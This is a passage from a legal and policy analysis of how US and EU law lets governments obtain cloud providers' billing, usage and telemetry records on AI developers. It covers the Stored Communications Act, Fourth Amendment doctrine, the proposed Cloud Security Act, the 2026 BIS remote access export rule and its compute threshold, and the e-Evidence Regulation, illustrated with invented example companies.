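The act's text still lets investigators use a subpoena or court order to get the contents of files held by a remote computing service, if they notify the customer first. But in 2010 a federal appeals court held in *United States v. Warshak* that the Fourth Amendment protects the contents of stored email, and prosecutors have generally obtained warrants for content since.

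| Information | Example from Heron | Least demanding tool |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and payment | Company name, address, bank account | Subpoena |
| Service history | Date the account opened, kinds of service used | Subpoena |
| Sessions | When staff logged in, and from which internet addresses | Subpoena |
| Detailed usage | 1,024 machines in Oregon for 744 hours | Probably a court order |
| Telemetry | Power draw, traffic between machines | Court order |
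| Content | Code, training data, the model | Warrant, in practice |

It is unclear whether the list covers detailed usage records. "Types of service" could include the fact that Heron rents machines with eight AI chips each, or only the fact that it rents machines. "Session times and durations" most naturally means the periods when somebody was logged in, although a prosecutor could argue that the machines' 31 days of running were also a session. The list doesn't include the number of machines under any reading. An investigator who wanted to do compute accounting would be safer with a court order.

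This limits what regulators can learn, because a court order requires a criminal investigation and an agency's own subpoena may not require one. BIS, the export control bureau, could use its subpoena powers in a regulatory inquiry to find out who Heron was and how Heron paid. It probably could not get the chip-hours without a criminal investigation.

National security letters may not fill the gap, because the statute behind them covers electronic communication services. A company that only rents out processing could argue that it isn't one.

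Officials can require a provider to preserve the records it already holds about a customer for 90 days while they seek an order, and they can renew the request for another 90. American orders reach a covered provider's data wherever it is stored, so the provider's choice of data centre doesn't matter much, as Daskal (2026) explains in *Unpacking and Updating the CLOUD Act*. But officials must already have a customer in mind to use any of these tools.

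### Gag orders

The government doesn't have to tell Heron when it requests non-content records. The provider may tell Heron unless a court issues a nondisclosure order (gag order). A judge can impose one for as long as the judge considers appropriate if there is reason to believe that notice would endanger someone, prompt a suspect to flee, lead to the destruction of evidence or the intimidation of witnesses, or otherwise seriously harm an investigation or delay a trial.

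A customer who never learns of a demand can't contest it. *Data Proxies for the Stored Communications Act* (Kris, 2026) gives the example of a customer who loses the chance to protect confidential dealings with a lawyer. An AI developer might also want to object that an order for detailed telemetry would expose trade secrets. The provider could object on the developer's behalf, but it has less reason to spend money protecting somebody else's secrets.

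Kris, a former head of the Justice Department's national security division, proposes that customers be able to appoint an independent "data proxy" in their contracts. If a demand came with a gag order, the provider could ask the court for permission to notify the proxy. The judge would have to find it more likely than not that the proxy was trustworthy, would obey the gag order, and would not let the customer find out. The proxy could then go to court on the customer's behalf. This would help Heron if the government demanded its records, but not if a provider volunteered them, because there would be no demand to contest.

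### The bar on volunteering records

The act forbids a provider from voluntarily giving a customer's records to a government agency. The ban covers records as well as content, so it applies to every line of Heron's bill. A customer can sue a provider that knowingly breaks the rule and recover actual damages, with a minimum of $1,000. Actual damages could be far larger for an AI company whose research plans had reached a competitor.

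Besides the emergency exception, a provider can volunteer records if the customer consents, or if disclosure is necessary to run the service or protect the provider's own rights or property. Another exception covers reports of child sexual abuse material to a national clearing house. If Heron paid with stolen cards, the provider could disclose its records to protect its own property. But if Heron pays on time and is only training a very large model, none of these exceptions clearly applies.

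Consent looks like the most useful exception for AI. A provider could add a clause to its contracts saying it will report to the Commerce Department any customer who uses more than a stated number of chip-hours. Courts disagree about how far such terms bind people. In one case Lu describes, a user's agreement to Microsoft's terms counted as consent to a search of files on its storage service. In other cases, judges held that general terms did not remove a user's expectation of privacy. One judge distinguished between a passing mention of the police and a clear warning that the company would actively help them.

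Those cases involved ordinary people who had probably never read the terms. A lease of 30,000 chips is a negotiated contract with lawyers on both sides, so a specific reporting clause should be much easier to defend. But a customer who disliked the clause could rent from a provider that didn't insist on it. A law could prevent this by requiring every provider to include the clause, though a customer could then argue that its consent wasn't voluntary.

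The bar covers only disclosures to federal, state and local agencies in the United States. The act therefore does not stop a provider from giving Heron's billing records to another provider, a private auditor or the French government, though Heron's contract might well forbid it. This helps the proposals to combine customers' records across providers and to have private auditors check them. It would be harder to treat an auditor as private if it simply passed the records on to the Commerce Department.

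### The Cloud Security Act

On 26 June 2026, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, announced a bill to add an exception for customers tied to US adversaries. They wanted to address the gap in export controls on rented chips. According to *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (2026), from Gottheimer's office, a provider that notices such a customer currently takes a legal risk if it tells the government.

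The U.S. House of Representatives' *Cloud Security Act* (2026) would amend the Stored Communications Act's exceptions for both records and content. A provider could therefore volunteer a customer's files as well as its billing records, though it usually can't read the files. Gottheimer's office says the disclosures would go to the Commerce Department when a provider suspects that customers associated with US adversaries are misusing its service. The bill also refers to the Export Control Reform Act, which BIS enforces.

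#### Voluntary reports or compulsory checks

The two sponsors described the bill differently in the same press release. Gottheimer's office said the bill would allow providers to "voluntarily report" suspected misuse. Moolenaar said it would "require them to protect their products and American national security" by verifying their users' identities.

The bill's text supports Gottheimer. Its official title refers to "exceptions for notifications", and the provisions it amends list what a provider may do despite the bar on disclosure. Adding to those lists permits more disclosures but does not require a provider to check anyone.

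Moolenaar's description fits an earlier draft that Gottheimer prepared in January, the U.S. House of Representatives' *To require know your customer rules for United States cloud computing companies* (2026). Under that draft, the Commerce Department would have had to make American providers verify the identity of their foreign customers. If a customer was associated with a "specified foreign entity", the provider would have passed the verification to the intelligence agencies and to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. Commerce would also have had to ban customers it found using American cloud services for malicious cyber activity.

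The January draft would have been less useful for finding training runs than its title suggests. The title refers to foreign entities that train AI models in American data centres, but the duties applied whatever a customer was doing and had no compute threshold. Reports on a Chinese online shop and a Chinese AI laboratory would both have contained a verified identity but no chip-hours. The draft would also have brought back the cost of checking foreign customers of every size, which drew many complaints in 2024.

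#### Which customers it would cover

The January draft took its definition of "specified foreign entity" from the tax code, and the June bill uses the same term and also cites the tax code. Congress wrote that definition in 2025 to keep certain foreign companies from benefiting from clean-energy tax credits. It covers, among others, companies incorporated or based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, and those companies' majority-owned subsidiaries.

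Suppose a developer in Beijing sets up a subsidiary in Singapore, which leases 10,000 H100s from an American provider. The provider's sales staff learn who the parent company is, and its engineers see chip activity that looks like a large training run. Today the provider can close the account, but it can tell BIS why only under one of the existing exceptions. Under the bill, a provider that suspected misuse could send BIS the customer's name, bills and telemetry without waiting for a subpoena.

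The exception would not cover Kestrel, the French start-up, and it would not cover Heron even with a foreign investor holding 30% of Heron's shares. The bill would therefore resolve only a small part of the conflict between the Stored Communications Act and standing reports. A rule requiring providers to report every foreign customer above a compute threshold would still need its own exception from Congress.

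The bill would also let the provider decide whether to investigate its customers. A provider that never asked who owned the Singapore company would have no suspicions to report. The new exception would mainly help a provider that already wanted to cooperate but whose lawyers advised against it.

#### Later use and current status

Customers whom a provider wrongly suspects have a strong interest in what BIS could do with a report afterwards. The existing exceptions mostly permit disclosure without limiting how an agency may use, keep or share what it receives. The U.S. Senate's *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026* (2026), a separate and much broader bill, has a section on minimisation standards for voluntary disclosures. Minimisation usually means discarding irrelevant information and restricting who can see the rest. It would be sensible to pair such rules with the Cloud Security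 Act, especially because a wrongly reported customer might never learn of the report.

Gottheimer introduced the Cloud Security Act on 30 June, with Moolenaar as the only co-sponsor, and the House referred it to the Judiciary Committee. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless it becomes law before then.

### From bank cheques to phone locations

Congress can add exceptions to the Stored Communications Act, but not to the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and usually requires a warrant when police look for evidence of a crime. A warrant requires probable cause, and training a large model is not enough to establish it. If the amendment protected billing records, courts would probably strike down a law that made providers report them.

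Under the third-party doctrine, the Fourth Amendment generally doesn't protect cloud billing records. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a bank customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in cancelled cheques and deposit slips. The customer had voluntarily given the information to the bank, whose employees saw it in the ordinary course of business, and so took the risk that the bank would pass it on. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the court applied the same reasoning to the telephone numbers a person dials. The government later relied on *Smith* to defend its bulk collection of telephone records.

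A cloud bill closely resembles those records. Heron tells the provider what it wants to rent, the provider has to count the hours to charge for them, and both want the count to be right. Lu concludes that the Fourth Amendment probably won't protect records of computing purchased, usage logs and similar data.

The Supreme Court refused to extend the third-party doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police investigating robberies of Radio Shack shops had obtained seven days of a suspect's location records from a phone company without a warrant. The phone's connections to nearby masts had recorded his location an average of 101 times a day. The court held that obtaining the records was a search. Phones go almost everywhere their owners go, so the records revealed a great deal about the suspect's life, and few people choose to share such records in any real sense. Police could also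 use them to retrace anyone's past movements, including those of people nobody had suspected at the time.

The U.S. Supreme Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on 29 June 2026, the day before Gottheimer introduced the Cloud Security Act. The case arose from the robbery of a credit union in Virginia. Police had no suspect, so they got a warrant requiring Google to search for phones that had been within 150 metres of the building around the time of the robbery. Google first gave them anonymous data on 19 devices, then more data on nine, and finally the names of three users, including Okello Chatrie. The data came from Location History, a Google service that records a phone's position about every two minutes.

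The court held, by six votes to three, that the police had carried out a search. Justice Kagan, writing for the majority, rejected the government's argument that two hours of data was too little to count. The court also held that Google users had not given up their privacy by switching the service on, because a phone owner does not truly share information with a company just by using a phone in the ordinary way. It left open whether the warrant was valid.

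### Could detailed usage records get the same protection?

After *Carpenter*, a customer might have argued that three years of second-by-second logs deserved protection even if a single month's bill was an ordinary business record. *Chatrie* makes that argument harder. According to the majority, Fourth Amendment protection does not depend on how much information officials collect or how good it is. WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026) calls this a categorical approach, in which the nature of the information matters more than how much of it officials request. If usage records are a protected kind of information, even Heron's four-line bill is protected. If they aren't, keeping them for longer seems unlikely to change that.

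Usage records resemble location data in some ways. A provider's software creates them automatically, they cover every customer, and an official can search them years later. Chip-level telemetry could be much more frequent than one reading every two minutes. Customers also use the records themselves to control costs and find idle machines, much as Google's users consult Location History to remember where they have been. The majority in *Chatrie* gave some weight to that use. A provider's business reasons for keeping usage records don't settle the matter either, because the phone companies in *Carpenter* also kept their records for business purposes.

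The records reveal very different things, however. The U.S. Supreme Court was concerned about visits to psychiatrists, political meetings and private homes. Heron's logs would show when a company ran its machines and perhaps which experiments it thought worth repeating. That information is commercially sensitive, but it doesn't reveal anyone's private life. The court also held in *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950) that companies cannot claim the same right to privacy as individuals.

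Renting 8,192 chips is also more deliberate than carrying a phone. An AI start-up may have no practical alternative to the cloud, but it negotiates for the chips and expects the provider to count them.

A private person would have a better case than Heron. If someone rented a single chip to run a personal chatbot, detailed activity logs could show when that person was awake, and perhaps how often they used the chatbot in the middle of the night. A high compute threshold would keep such people out of a reporting scheme, which gives lawmakers a constitutional as well as a practical reason to set the threshold high.

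Other recent opinions and rulings also suggest that Heron would lose. Dissenting in *Chatrie*, Justice Alito wrote that records such as a person's Amazon purchases or log of Venmo payments fall squarely within the third-party doctrine and that the majority had not openly changed this, though he warned that its reasoning could spread to them. WilmerHale expects courts to protect information more readily the more a user treats it as their own or the more it reveals about personal activities. According to the lawyer William Fallon, Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held in *Commonwealth v. Kurtz* (2025) that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google search records. Search histories reveal a good deal more than chip-hours do. *Kurtz* came before *Chatrie*, though, and another court might now decide such a case differently.

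Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the result in *Chatrie* but not the reasoning, would ask whether the government had searched a person's own "papers or effects". Under that test, a provider's ledger seems to belong to the provider rather than the customer. A contract that gave the customer ownership of its usage data might change that.

If courts did protect usage records, unknown developers would become especially difficult to find. An official would have to ask a provider which of its customers had used more than, say, 7 million chip-hours. Like the police in *Chatrie*, the official would be starting from a set of facts and working back to a name. The court did not decide when a warrant can authorise such a search. Two justices would have found the search in *Chatrie* unreasonable, partly because its later stages let the police ask for more data without going back to a judge.

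#### The provider's own rights

A provider can object to a search of its own records even when its customers cannot. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a city law that let police inspect hotels' guest registers on demand, because hotels could be penalized for refusing before they had a chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand. SB 1047's duty to hand over records on request would have needed a similar opportunity for review.

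A later case involved something even closer to a standing reporting requirement. New York City passed a law in 2018 that required home-sharing companies to send it monthly data on their hosts, including names, addresses and fees. Airbnb and a rival sued, and in January 2019 a federal judge blocked the law before it took effect, finding that it probably violated the companies' own Fourth Amendment rights. The judge objected mainly to the law's breadth, since it covered a huge number of hosts whom the city had no reason to suspect.

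Cloud providers could make the same argument against bulk access to their billing records. It would be weaker against a rule that required reports on only the few customers above a compute threshold. Such a rule would still require records about companies not suspected of wrongdoing, so its defenders would need to show that it served a regulatory purpose and wasn't just a way for police to avoid warrants.

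### Encrypted content

Lu thinks that customers' content has much stronger protection than usage metrics. The big cloud companies let customers encrypt their data and keep the keys. They also offer confidential computing, which uses protected areas in recent chips to hide data even from the provider. Lu compares encryption to a lock on a briefcase. Courts have long held that people who lock a container can reasonably expect its contents to stay private, and a few judges have applied the same reasoning to encrypted files.

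The legal scholar Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encryption cannot create a right to privacy. He compared it to writing in a foreign language, which the police have always been free to translate once they lawfully obtain it. Critics answer that a good encryption key can't be guessed the way a language can be learned. Lu found that courts had not settled whether people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in cloud-stored data. *Chatrie*, decided later, supports such an expectation. The majority listed emails, documents, photographs and calendars among the things that users reasonably regard as their own even when Google stores them.

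Telemetry falls between a bill and an encrypted file in how strongly privacy law protects it. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court held that police needed a warrant to point a heat sensor at a house, even though the sensor detected only warmth from the walls. A data centre's power draw is a similarly indirect sign of what goes on inside. But the provider owns the building and already measures its power use to keep the service running, so Heron would have trouble claiming the privacy a homeowner has. Heron's claim would be stronger if the measurements were detailed enough to reveal something about the training data.

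### When a provider acts for the government

The Fourth Amendment restricts only the government, so private companies may inspect the data they hold if other laws allow it. However, if a company searches mainly to help the government, courts may treat it as a government agent and apply the amendment to its searches. Lu draws on cases about child sexual abuse material, which online companies must report when they find it but don't have to search for.

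Federal appeals courts use different tests to decide whether a company that conducted a search acted as a government agent. Some ask whether the government knew of the search and accepted it, and whether the company meant to help the police or had aims of its own. Others ask whether the company performed a public function, whether the government compelled the search, or whether the company and the government cooperated. In a 2020 case also called *United States v. Miller*, a court found that Google was not an agent when it compared users' files with known abuse images, because no law required it to. A year later, another court accepted Facebook's brief statement that it had "an independent business purpose" for monitoring its platform.

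Lu argues that the Commerce Department's proposed rule would not have made providers into government agents, because it required them only to report what they knew, not to search for more. That seems mostly right, though the rule counted awareness of a high probability as knowledge, which might have led a cautious provider to search. A law that required providers to scan customers' training data would be much more vulnerable to challenge, since providers have no business reason to scan it.

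A law that relied on billing records would be safe on this point, because a provider has to add up a customer's chip-hours to charge for them, and reading its own records isn't a search of the customer's property. Workload classification from telemetry is less clearly safe. Providers often already do something similar to improve their services, so they have their own reason to do it. But a provider that built a classifier only because a statute required it to find training runs would not have that defence. The Cloud Security Act avoids most of the problem by leaving the decision to the provider.

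Automated classifiers raise another difficulty. Officials who receive the results of a private search can repeat it without a warrant, but can't go beyond what the private party saw. Appeals courts disagree about how this applies when software flags a file and no employee opens it. Two have held that officials who then opened the file exceeded the private search, and two others that they only confirmed what the software had already found. If a provider's classifier flagged Heron and officials used the flag to examine Heron's data without a warrant, they could face the same dispute. Having an employee review each flag would help, and would also catch some false alarms.

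### Compelled statements about customers

A compulsory report is compelled speech under the First Amendment, but courts are lenient when a business only has to disclose facts. Under the test from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel*, a 1985 case about lawyers' advertising, the information must be purely factual and uncontroversial, and the requirement must not be unjustified or too burdensome. Lu expects that a requirement to report customers' names, payment details and computing use would pass easily, because providers already collect the information and courts would probably accept national security as a good enough reason.

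A provider's opinion about whether a model could help hackers would probably fail the "purely factual" part of the test, so a court would demand a stronger justification. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law on similar grounds. The law required social media companies to report how they defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation, which the court said would reveal their opinions on controversial subjects.

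The number of operations is less clearly factual than Lu's analysis suggests. Chip-hours are a fact, but converting them into operations requires assumptions that could change Heron's March total by a factor of five. A provider could reasonably object to certifying such a guess as true. Lawmakers could avoid the dispute by asking for chip-hours and chip models, or by putting the formula and its assumptions in the regulation so that the provider would only have to do the arithmetic.

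Lu's last objection is to back doors, software that lets a provider or the government get around a customer's encryption. In 2016 the FBI obtained an order requiring Apple to write software to help unlock a gunman's iPhone. Apple argued that this was compelled speech, but the FBI got into the phone another way before the courts settled the question. Lu thinks forcing cloud providers to write decryption tools would be unconstitutional, because their code expresses a public commitment to privacy and because a back door affecting every customer would be far too broad.

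The claim about breadth is the stronger of the two. Courts distinguish code that expresses ideas from code that only performs a function, and a decryption tool could easily be the second kind. But a reporting duty based on billing records wouldn't require anyone to write such a tool. The argument matters for proposals that would require providers to check what a model was trained on or what it can do.

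## The US remote access rule of November 2026

Until November 2026, American export controls limited which AI chips Chinese companies could buy but not which ones they could rent. In January 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued an advisory opinion that supplying computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the export regulations. In its view, no export took place because the chips stayed where they were. BIS reaffirmed that position in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

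The result was odd because BIS already looked past a buyer's location when it controlled sales. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to ship advanced chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or certain other countries, even if the company operates elsewhere. BIS restated this requirement in May 2026 in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*. A seller therefore needed a licence to ship 10,000 H100s to a Beijing developer's subsidiary in Singapore, but a data centre in Singapore could rent the subsidiary the same number of H100s without one.

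The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, closes much of this gap. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect before the public comment period, which runs until 19 January 2027. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that BIS relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to skip the usual notice and comment process. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal on foreign cloud customers went through that process and never became law.

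### Which rentals need a licence

The rule attaches the licence requirement to the chip itself and doesn't declare that renting out a chip is an export. Anyone who exports an advanced chip, re-exports it from one foreign country to another, or transfers it within a foreign country needs a licence if they have "knowledge" that it will go into certain data centres. The requirement applies to data centres that supply more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), directly or indirectly, to companies that are headquartered in Macau or "Country Group D:5", or have an ultimate parent there.

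Group D:5 consists of countries under a US arms embargo. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* lists 22 members, including China, Russia, Iran and Venezuela. Under its text, the rule applies to customers headquartered in those countries, even if the data centre is elsewhere, such as in Norway. Johnson instead describes the rule as restricting sales to data centres in Group D:5 countries, which doesn't match the text.

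BIS also covers changes in how installed chips are used, because most of the world's AI chips are already installed and a rule about shipments alone would do little for years. Suppose a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, bought 20,000 H100s in 2024 for local customers and now wants to lease 1,000 of them to the Singapore subsidiary. The new use counts as a transfer even though no chip moves, so the operator needs a licence first. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's alert, notes that this applies even to an operator who took no part in the original export. The operator also cannot avoid the rule by building the chips into foreign-made equipment, because BIS has removed the usual allowance for products with only a small share of American content.

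This design probably leaves out US data centres. Chips that stay in the United States are neither exported nor transferred within a foreign country, and the rule's stated purpose concerns computing power in foreign data centres, although BIS does refer to data centres "wherever located". If the Singapore subsidiary rented its 10,000 H100s in Oregon, the provider would apparently not need a licence under this rule. Its main legal way to tell BIS about the customer would still be one of the exceptions in the Stored Communications Act.

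#### Knowledge and due diligence

The "knowledge" standard is much the same as in the 2024 proposal, which required a provider to judge what a model might be able to do. Under the 2026 rule, the provider instead has to know who controls its customer and how many chips the customer rents, which is much easier to determine.

BIS also requires data centres and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on customers, which includes checking for any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in the listed countries. This is broader than the licensing test, which depends on a customer's headquarters and ultimate parent. A Singapore start-up with a 30% Chinese shareholder may not need a licence, but its provider still has to identify the shareholder and work out whether anyone in China controls the company. A developer that moved its head office from Beijing to Singapore would be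 harder to assess, because the provider would have to judge whether the move was genuine.

Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) had already advised data centres in February that the government expected risk-based checks in return for access to controlled chips. The duty now applies along the whole supply chain. A company selling chips to the Johor data centre has to consider who will rent them, so it has a reason to ask for the operator's customer list, but the operator has commercial reasons not to share it.

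### Twelve million TPP in chips and operations

TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of those operations, so an H100 has a TPP of 989 × 16, or about 15,800. Perkins Coie reports that the quotas in the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, allowed many countries 790 million TPP each, or roughly 50,000 high-end chips. That also works out to about 15,800 TPP per chip.

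The new threshold then works out as follows:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

760 chips × 8,760 hours × 1.42 × 10^18 operations an hour ≈ 9.5 × 10^24 operations a year

The second line assumes 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilization. In a year, a customer right at the threshold could therefore perform just under the 10^25 operations specified in the European Union's AI Act, and would pay about $20 million at $3 per chip-hour. The total would be about twice as high in 8-bit arithmetic. Reaching 10^26 operations in 16-bit arithmetic would take more than ten years.

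The threshold is low compared with what the largest developers use. A run of 10^25 operations in 100 days needs about 2,900 H100s, nearly four times the threshold. Around 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s, each with a TPP of about 36,000, are enough to reach it. BIS says it wants to control computing power that companies could use for "training or running" advanced models, so a Chinese company that rents chips only to run models for its users also needs to stay under the threshold.

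The AI Diffusion Rule also set limits in TPP, but it would have capped how many chips a country could import, whoever used them. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule, and the November rule formally removes most of it. The new threshold is only 1.5% of one of those national caps. Because it depends on the customer, nobody can apply it without the information in a provider's customer and billing records.

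### Capacity supplied and operations consumed

Because the threshold measures capacity, a customer below it can do more work than one above it. A Chinese developer that rents 700 H100s for a year has 11.1 million TPP, which is below the limit but enough for about 8.7 × 10^24 operations. If another rents 1,000 H100s for a week, its 15.8 million TPP is above the limit, but it can perform only 2.4 × 10^23 operations, about a thirty-sixth as many.

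This is a crude measure of what a developer could train, but it is much easier to check against a bill than a count of operations, because the provider doesn't need to guess the utilization or the number format. Even a flat-rate lease specifies the capacity supplied.

The most important fields are the machine model, the number of machines, and the start and end times. The bill below is for machines that Plover, an invented Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing developer, rents in Johor. Each machine has eight H100s.

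| Machines | Place | Start | End | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Johor | 1 March, 00:00 | 21 March, 00:00 | 230,400 |
| 50 | Johor | 15 March, 00:00 | 1 April, 00:00 | 163,200 |

Neither order reaches the threshold, which would take 95 such machines. Plover's total for March, 393,600 chip-hours, is equivalent to 529 chips running all month, which is also below the threshold. But the two orders overlap from 15 to 20 March, when Plover has 110 machines, or 880 chips, with a combined TPP of 13.9 million. An official who saw only the monthly total would not see that Plover had crossed the threshold. To prove compliance, a provider would have to show that Plover never had more than 94 machines at once across all its accounts.

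The place column helps to show which data centre supplied the machines, but a billing region can contain several data centres. BIS adds up capacity across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The bill does not show whether two sites meet that description, so the provider would also need to produce its network plans.

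The bill also shows Plover's name but not that of its parent in Beijing. To identify the parent, an investigator would need company registers and the provider's due diligence file. If Plover rented through a Malaysian reseller, the bill would not show Plover's name either. The rule covers indirect access, so the data centre would have to ask the reseller who its customers were.

#### Whose capacity counts

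Descriptions of the rule leave unclear whether the limit applies to each customer headquartered in a listed country or to all such customers together. BIS's preamble refers to a significant volume of computing power for "an entity", while its summary and the law firm Morrison Foerster refer to "companies". Under the first reading, a data centre could rent 700 H100s to each of ten unrelated Chinese companies without a licence. Under the second, renting that many to just two of them would exceed the limit. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing that serves these customers from the rest, and recommends that companies comment on the threshold and on how BIS adds up capacity.

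Under either reading, a customer can stay below the threshold by splitting its order among providers. Four unconnected providers could each rent Plover 740 H100s, for a total of 2,960. Using all the chips to train one model would be difficult, and linking the sites to do so might make them count as linked data centres. But Plover could run separate experiments at each site without linking them. No single provider's bill would show a rental above the threshold. Somebody would have to combine the four bills to find the total, and the rule's official summary describes no system for doing so.

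### Recommender systems and existing customers

BIS exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. It says these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. Several of China's biggest technology companies depend on recommendations for much of their business, so this could be a large exemption.

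The exemption is also the part of the rule that is hardest to check with billing records. Suppose Plover's parent runs a video app and rents 5,000 H100s to recommend videos. The bill would be the same if the machines were used to train a language model. Telemetry might help, because recommender systems tend to use a lot of memory, and traffic from users should rise and fall during the day. But companies also train recommender models, and Plover could switch some of the chips to other work at night. The exemption brings back the problem of classifying workloads, which the TPP threshold had otherwise avoided.

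Data centres that were already supplying customers above the threshold have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions", a threat to operators that need to buy more American chips. Their old bills would be the obvious evidence of what they were supplying before the rule was published. But Morrison Foerster says BIS makes "significant but contestable" assertions about whether earlier arrangements of this kind were legal, so an operator might hesitate to send BIS several years of invoices, even to support a licence application.

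### What reaches the government

Under the rule, BIS learns about customers mainly through licence applications. An operator that wants to lease 1,000 H100s to Plover must apply before the lease begins, and would presumably have to say who Plover is and how much it wants to rent. BIS would therefore see the planned capacity, not the hours later billed. It reviews each application individually, and could require usage reports as a condition of approval.

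A related rule from January gives an idea of how much detail BIS may want. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) relaxed its policy on selling chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China, replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. In exchange, applicants had to check their customers' identities and list remote users tied to China and certain other countries. Such a list helps show who a data centre serves, but not how many chips each user has.

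An American provider applying for a licence can resolve the conflict with the Stored Communications Act more easily than a provider under the 2024 proposal could, because Plover has a strong reason to consent to the disclosure if it won't get the chips otherwise.

The rule's official summary mentions regular reports only for a different requirement. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Chips going to companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if reports are filed. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, describes the reports as monthly, and Morrison Foerster says whoever exports, re-exports or transfers the chips must file them. A chip exporter knows what it shipped and to whom, but often doesn't know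 who logged in afterwards, so these reports should be better at showing where chips went than who used them.

Outside those two channels, BIS would mostly have to request billing records. The export regulations have long required parties to an export to keep contracts, accounts and financial records for five years and produce them on request, and the November rule amends the parts on record-keeping and special reports. Bills would then serve as evidence in an inquiry about a particular data centre. This is much closer to the records on request in SB 1047 than to the twice-yearly reports on every customer that Avellar and Grunewald proposed.

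That arrangement works well for checking operators that applied for a licence, but poorly for finding those that should have applied but did not. BIS is short of staff, and many of the data centres are in countries where its officials have limited powers. But foreign operators have a strong reason to answer questions, because they could lose access to American chips. BIS also says it may punish countries that tolerate evasion, for example with import restrictions or new licence requirements.

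The rule makes large training runs in general only slightly more visible. The remote access requirement doesn't apply to Kestrel, the French start-up, even if it rents 30,000 chips in Malaysia, because its headquarters are in Lyon. Nor does it apply to Heron. The rule also can't reveal what a Chinese developer does with chips in its own data centres, or with chips smuggled into China, which leave no trace on an American provider's bill. Johnson reports that Megaspeed, a company under scrutiny in Washington, made $12 billion in deals with Nvidia and that some of the chips may have gone to China.

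### Responses, and the Remote Access Security Act

On the day the rule came out, John Moolenaar, the co-sponsor of the Cloud Security Act, called it an important step towards keeping chips "out of ill-intentioned hands" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). Law firms advising industry were more wary. Morrison Foerster says that some of the changes were unexpected and will significantly affect many businesses, and suggests that companies consider objecting through their trade associations.

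BIS stated in its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The rule's authorship could matter because BIS still has to interpret the threshold, decide what the recommender exemption covers and rule on each application.

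How strictly it will do so is uncertain. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, describes a choice between bargaining with China over technology controls and enforcing them robustly, and considers a middle path more likely. Case-by-case licensing would be compatible with all three approaches. If BIS approves most applications, the rule will be less a ban than a way for the government to learn which large Chinese customers are renting chips abroad. If it refuses most of them, customers will have a stronger reason to split their orders or hide their owners, and officials will learn less from the remaining records.

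The Remote Access Security Act would give the controls a firmer legal basis. It would amend the Export Control Reform Act so that the Commerce Department could regulate remote access to controlled items directly, as it does exports, re-exports and transfers. BIS would no longer have to treat a new lease as a change in how a chip is used, and it could write rules for chips in the United States as well as abroad. The House passed the bill by a large majority in January 2026, but it still needs the Senate's approval. Like the Cloud Security Act, it will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

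## European evidence orders and the EU AI Act

Kestrel, the invented French start-up that leases 30,000 H100s from an American provider, falls outside the US remote access rule, but two European laws cover it. The e-Evidence Regulation lets prosecutors demand its billing records from the cloud provider during a criminal case. The AI Act requires Kestrel itself to tell the European Commission about a very large model. Neither law lets officials search providers' records for training runs they don't already know about.

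### Orders for billing records

A French prosecutor who wanted records from a provider in Ireland previously had to go through the Irish authorities, which could take months, or rely on the provider's goodwill. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1543* (2023), usually called the e-Evidence Regulation, lets the prosecutor send a European Production Order directly to the provider's designated office or legal representative in another member state, regardless of where the provider stores the data.

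The EU's e-Evidence Regulation has applied since August 2026, according to Eurojust, the EU agency that helps national prosecutors work together. Heuking's *E-Evidence Act in Force* (2026) gives the date as 18 August and notes that Denmark is exempt. Houthoff's *The EU e-Evidence Regulation enters into force* (2026) reports that the Netherlands and many other countries had not fully implemented the regulation by that date. Providers have to answer orders despite these gaps, and authorities had begun sending them by late September, according to Morrison Foerster's *A MoFo Privacy Minute Q&A* (2026).

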